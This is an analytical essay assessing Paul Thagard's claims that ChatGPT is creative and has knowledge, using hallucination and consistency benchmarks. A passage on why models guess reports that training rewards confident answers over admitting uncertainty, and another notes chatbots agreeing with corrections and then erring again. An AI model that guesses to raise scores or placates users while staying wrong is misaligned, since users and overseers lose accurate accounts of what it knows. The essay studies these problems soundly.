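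In AbductionBench, longer written reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. This may be because hard questions lead to both long answers and wrong ones, but the result is still a reason not to take an elaborate explanation as a sign of good thinking. Salimi and colleagues treat what a model writes about its reasoning as output to study, not as a faithful record of its computation, which is a sounder approach than Thagard's in the gooble example.

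*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) needs no judge because a program can check the answers exactly. Its problems describe small artificial worlds in formal logic, along with a general rule that has exceptions, just as penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. The model must describe the exceptions in a way that reconciles the rule with the observed facts. These problems are far from the theories scientists argue about, but a model earns no credit for sounding plausible. Most real abduction falls between these problems and scientific theories, and for such cases Salimi and colleagues warn in their survey that higher accuracy does not by itself show genuine explanatory inference.

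### Creativity

Thagard describes creative products as novel, surprising and valuable. These criteria apply to the product, not the experience of making it, so a machine without consciousness or emotions could in principle meet them. In the 2024 paper, he rejects the claim that ChatGPT cannot be creative, and he counts both making art and forming new explanatory hypotheses as creative work.

He is also impressed by the art. In 2023 he asked one of the new models for a poem about AI, and he calls the result elegant and two of its lines chilling. Those lines describe circuits humming "with thoughts so deep" and end with the question of whether people are "the shepherds or the sheep". He says that ChatGPT and other models have made him images far better than any he could make himself, and that other programs compose enjoyable songs. He thinks the poems and stories ChatGPT writes in a second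 are better than what most people could produce in hours or days.

This is good evidence of value, but weaker evidence of novelty or surprise. Beating most people at verse mainly takes competence, since most people cannot write a decent sonnet. The couplet is neat, but its rhyme and its contrast between shepherds and sheep are both very old. Thagard acknowledges that skeptics can point to the way models are trained, and that artists and publishers can legitimately complain of copying. These objections are hard to settle for poems and pictures, because people disagree about quality and nobody can search all of a model's training data for something similar.

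Explanatory hypotheses are easier to check when they are written as computer programs. Salimi and colleagues describe GEAR, a 2025 test that scores a model's sets of such hypotheses for consistency, generalizability and diversity. Diversity is the closest of these to novelty, but a model can offer different hypotheses that people have all thought of before. Thagard says AI can already do AI research by forming new hypotheses and testing them with experiments run on computers. Such a success would be better evidence of creativity than a sonnet, because the experiment can show whether the idea works and experts can judge whether it is new.

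## What ChatGPT's errors show about its knowledge

Thagard thinks ChatGPT knows a good deal but admits that it often gets things wrong. He treats its errors, its poor training sources, and its limited ability to correct itself as serious reasons to doubt its knowledge.

Thagard dislikes "hallucination", the usual word for ChatGPT's errors. People who hallucinate usually see or hear things that aren't there, such as strange animals or voices, while most of ChatGPT's mistakes are verbal. He adds that people are usually not responsible for hallucinations, which come from mental illness or drugs such as LSD, but can be responsible for false beliefs when they should have known better. He also rejects "confabulation", which normally means making errors while filling gaps in memory. He prefers "mistakes", "errors" or "falsehoods". "Confabulation" seems better than "hallucination", because ChatGPT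 often fills a gap with something plausible, as his own examples show.

### The guitarist and the dog

When Thagard's son Adam asked ChatGPT 3.5 who Paul Thagard was, it answered that he played guitar in a band called Rattlesnake Choir. The same model often made up references by combining believable authors, titles and journals. Thagard found that ChatGPT 4 avoided bogus references. But when he asked it to summarize his philosophy and describe how having a pet had affected it, the program gave a good summary and made up a dog and the dog's influence on his thought. By the end of 2024, the o1 model gave an excellent summary and wrote that there was no published record of his owning a pet. It then described how a pet might have influenced him.

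The last answer is better because o1 said it was imagining. Thagard's question assumed the pet existed, so a good answer had to challenge that assumption. But a few questions about one person can't show how often a model invents things. Monperrus (2026) applied the same idea more systematically in *MonperrusBench* by checking 29 models' answers about his own life against what he knew to be true.

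### How reliable does a knower have to be?

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as true justified belief. Thagard thinks this definition is too narrow, partly because people also know things through images and skills. He describes knowledge by its standard examples, its typical features and what it explains. One typical feature is justification by reliable processes, so frequent errors count against his claim that ChatGPT knows things.

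The skeptical argument draws on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the view that knowledge comes from processes that yield a good ratio of truths to falsehoods. On this view, if the processes in AI models are unreliable, the models know nothing. Thagard replies that people make mistakes too. His extreme example is Donald Trump, who made more than 30,000 false or misleading statements in four years as president, by the Washington Post's count. Thagard doesn't conclude that Trump knows nothing, because the mistakes cluster where his interests and ideology are at stake, and he is much less likely to be wrong about his family or his travels.

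Thagard concedes that it is harder to say where ChatGPT is dependable. Its own output lists specialized research, current events, complex legal and medical advice, cultural nuances and obscure interests as problem areas. Thagard notes that Goldman never set a minimum ratio of truths to falsehoods. He considers 3% falsehoods "pretty good" and 20% too unreliable, and thinks models that move steadily toward the lower rate would qualify as knowers.

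Thagard compares ChatGPT's errors with those of Wikipedia, which had many when it began in 2001 but by 2005 was about as accurate as the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The comparison supports the idea that an unreliable source can become a good one. However, nobody can correct the sentence about Thagard's dog in a language model the way an editor can correct a single sentence in Wikipedia, where anyone can see the change.

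A single error rate also doesn't show differences between subjects. Thagard bets that ChatGPT would do almost perfectly on national capitals, and he would call it reliable there even though it can't trace an answer to a source. This narrower claim is easier to defend than a general claim of reliability, because a program can know capitals without knowing anything about philosophers' pets.

### Where the percentages come from

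Thagard writes that ChatGPT is wrong 5% to 20% of the time, an estimate he attributes to OpenAI, but he also gives a more encouraging figure of about 3%. His notes cite one source for both, Metz's 2023 New York Times article *Chatbots May ‘Hallucinate’ More Often Than Many Realize*. The reprint in the Indian newspaper DT Next, *Beware*, includes the 3% figure but not the estimate attributed to OpenAI, so the origin of the higher range is unclear.

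The 3% figure comes from Vectara, a startup that asked chatbots to summarize news articles. OpenAI's systems invented information about 3% of the time, and a Google system 27% of the time. Vectara's researchers warned that the rates might be higher on other tasks. Simon Hughes, who led the project, said nobody could definitively measure how often chatbots invent things, because "you would have to look at all of the world's information."

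Thagard's other range, 0.7% to 29%, comes from Vectara's 2025 leaderboard, which used the same kind of task. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the articles had a median length of about 217 words and that an automatic detector checked each summary for unsupported statements. The rate is the share of summaries in which the detector found any. If each summary made ten claims, and each faulty summary had one false claim, a rate of 3% would mean that 0.3% of the claims were false. On this task, the ratio that matters to Goldman could therefore be better than Thagard's figure suggests.

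But the task hardly tests knowledge, since the model is given the article. The detector is also fallible. When Tamber and colleagues tested it on four collections of human-checked summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged about 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the summaries were deliberately difficult, but a detector this weak can't establish that a model's true rate is 0.7%. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which uses a different automatic judge, lists rates from about 6% to 21% for a selection of models.

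Harder material also raises hallucination rates. Vectara later introduced a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some much longer and more technical. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had rates above 10% on this set. Gemini-3-pro, a strong reasoning model, had a rate of 13.6%, while the much smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

A test at Washington State University is closer to what Thagard has in mind. Mesut Cicek and his colleagues gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked whether research had upheld them. According to the university's *AI gets a D*, ChatGPT was right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025. The 2025 score matches the 20% error rate that Thagard calls too unreliable. But the questions were hard, so the score is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT knows simple facts, such as that cows give milk.

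Improvement has not been steady either. IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), drawing on New York Times reporting, described new reasoning models that made more errors than their predecessors, with error rates as high as 79% on one test. A few months later, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was much less likely to hallucinate than earlier models. Thagard's impression that ChatGPT has improved is probably right overall, but a new model can reason better than its predecessor and still make more factual errors.

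### Why models guess

Thagard suggests that further progress may require training models to admit uncertainty. He cites Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models guess. They asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To produce only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that the rate at which it produces false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, leaving aside some correction terms that are usually small. Arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The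 share of such facts that appear only once in the training data roughly indicates how much the model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every document it learned from was correct.

This fits Thagard's experience well, since many documents discuss his philosophy and few if any discuss his pets. But Kalai and colleagues don't think such errors are inevitable in a finished system, because a program could answer only from a database and otherwise say "I don't know".

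They argue that later training fails to remove the guesses partly because developers want high scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The second guesses, gets five more right and scores 85. The second model ranks higher even though it gave 15 false answers and the first gave none. The first model is more reliable by Goldman's ratio of truths to falsehoods.

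Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include how confident a model should be before it answers. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9.

Their account also qualifies Thagard's claim that computers are immune from motivated reasoning because they have no emotions. Motivated reasoning is the human habit of reaching conclusions that suit one's goals. Even without emotions, a model can become biased toward answering if its training rewards answers more than admitting uncertainty.

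### Bad sources and the capital of Canada

Thagard also considers the objection that a model can't know anything if it learns from whatever is on the web. In 2024, Google's AI told people to eat rocks, presumably because the satirical site The Onion had recommended it. Companies have also trained models on posts from X and Reddit. More and more web text now comes from AI, and training on it can lower the quality and diversity of later models' answers. Thagard wants developers to choose better sources, such as Wikipedia.

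His conjecture that training gives a model something like explanatory coherence is also a reply to this objection, because a coherent picture of a subject could override stray errors. For example, if one document gives Toronto as the capital of Canada, the documents that give Ottawa will outweigh it.

Getting the Ottawa example right doesn't require coherence, because a model that followed the majority would do so. Kalai and colleagues observe that large models rarely get frequently mentioned facts wrong, such as Einstein's birthday, but can repeat errors from their training data, including common misconceptions. The advice about rocks is also a problem for Thagard, because it conflicts with nearly everything people have written about food and teeth.

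A better test would make coherence and frequency favor different answers. Researchers could train a small model on documents about an invented country, in which 60 documents name Brell as the capital and 40 name Tarn, while hundreds more place the parliament, ministries and embassies in Tarn. Asked for the capital, a model that follows frequency should answer Brell, and one that follows coherence should answer Tarn. If the model answered Tarn, but answered Brell when retrained without those hundreds of documents, that would be good evidence for Thagard's conjecture. Finding the constraints of explanatory coherence inside the network, as he proposes, would be stronger evidence.

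### Correcting mistakes

People can recognize a falsehood, work out how they came to believe it, and drop it. The skeptic says that ChatGPT has no goal of being accurate and no quick way to change its parameters. Thagard answers by listing remedies that ChatGPT offered, including user feedback, further training, outside databases, expert review and checks for consistency. He adds that people are often bad at changing their minds about politics, religion and romance.

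Most of these remedies involve people correcting the model, so step-by-step reasoning is a better example of self-correction. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in written steps, spelled out the word and counted one. Such reasoning helps when the model can work out the answer, but it can't supply a birthday the model has never been given. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that when users point out a mistake, chatbots often agree and then make another.

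### Marcus on common sense

Gary Marcus doubts that generative AI can match a toddler's common sense. He thinks the whole approach is fundamentally flawed, not just missing facts, and recommends "neurosymbolic" methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Thagard replies that Marcus finds real problems but generalizes too far. Broader training and step-by-step reasoning have already brought large improvements, and Thagard expects more from robots and from research on spatial reasoning. He complains that Marcus doesn't know how to build the alternative, though Thagard finds one technique for adding symbolic structure to neural networks promising. He would not be surprised if models equaled people in common sense within a few years.

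Later results on written questions have favored Thagard. The web page for SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, once carried the claim that people beat every model, but that claim is now crossed out. The human score of 83.7% is a rough standard because it came from only nine people, but Marcus can no longer point to a large human lead on this test.

### Right once and right every time

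*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy questions right consistently. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

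The first result is close to the 3% error rate that Thagard calls pretty good. The questions were also harder for models than ordinary ones, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. In the second result, one wrong answer can make a whole set count as wrong, so the models weren't necessarily wrong 14% of the time. If each of four independent answers is 97% likely to be right, all four will be right only about 89% of the time.

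The second result changes Thagard's comparison with people whose mistakes cluster in certain areas. Demanding consistency lowered the models' scores considerably, although each of the five could get at least one right answer in every family. The scores would barely have fallen if each model had always failed the same few families and never failed the rest. Many of the errors were therefore lapses on kinds of question the models could handle. A user can learn not to trust someone on politics, but it is harder to guard against a source that is right about the mugs in one conversation and wrong in the next.

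Thagard could point out that the errors did cluster somewhat, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But written questions have a similar problem. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, lowered six models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and by nearly 20 in law and ethics.

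People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people were given everyday reasoning questions they had already got wrong, and their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first. A fair comparison would hold people and models to the same standard on the same questions.

Thagard's bet about capital cities would be a good first test. Researchers could ask for each capital many times and in many wordings, including some that suggest a wrong city. If a model answered Ottawa every time, that would be strong evidence that it knows the capital of Canada, even if it made mistakes about dogs. The evidence would be weaker if it sometimes answered Toronto, even if its average error rate over all subjects was 3%.
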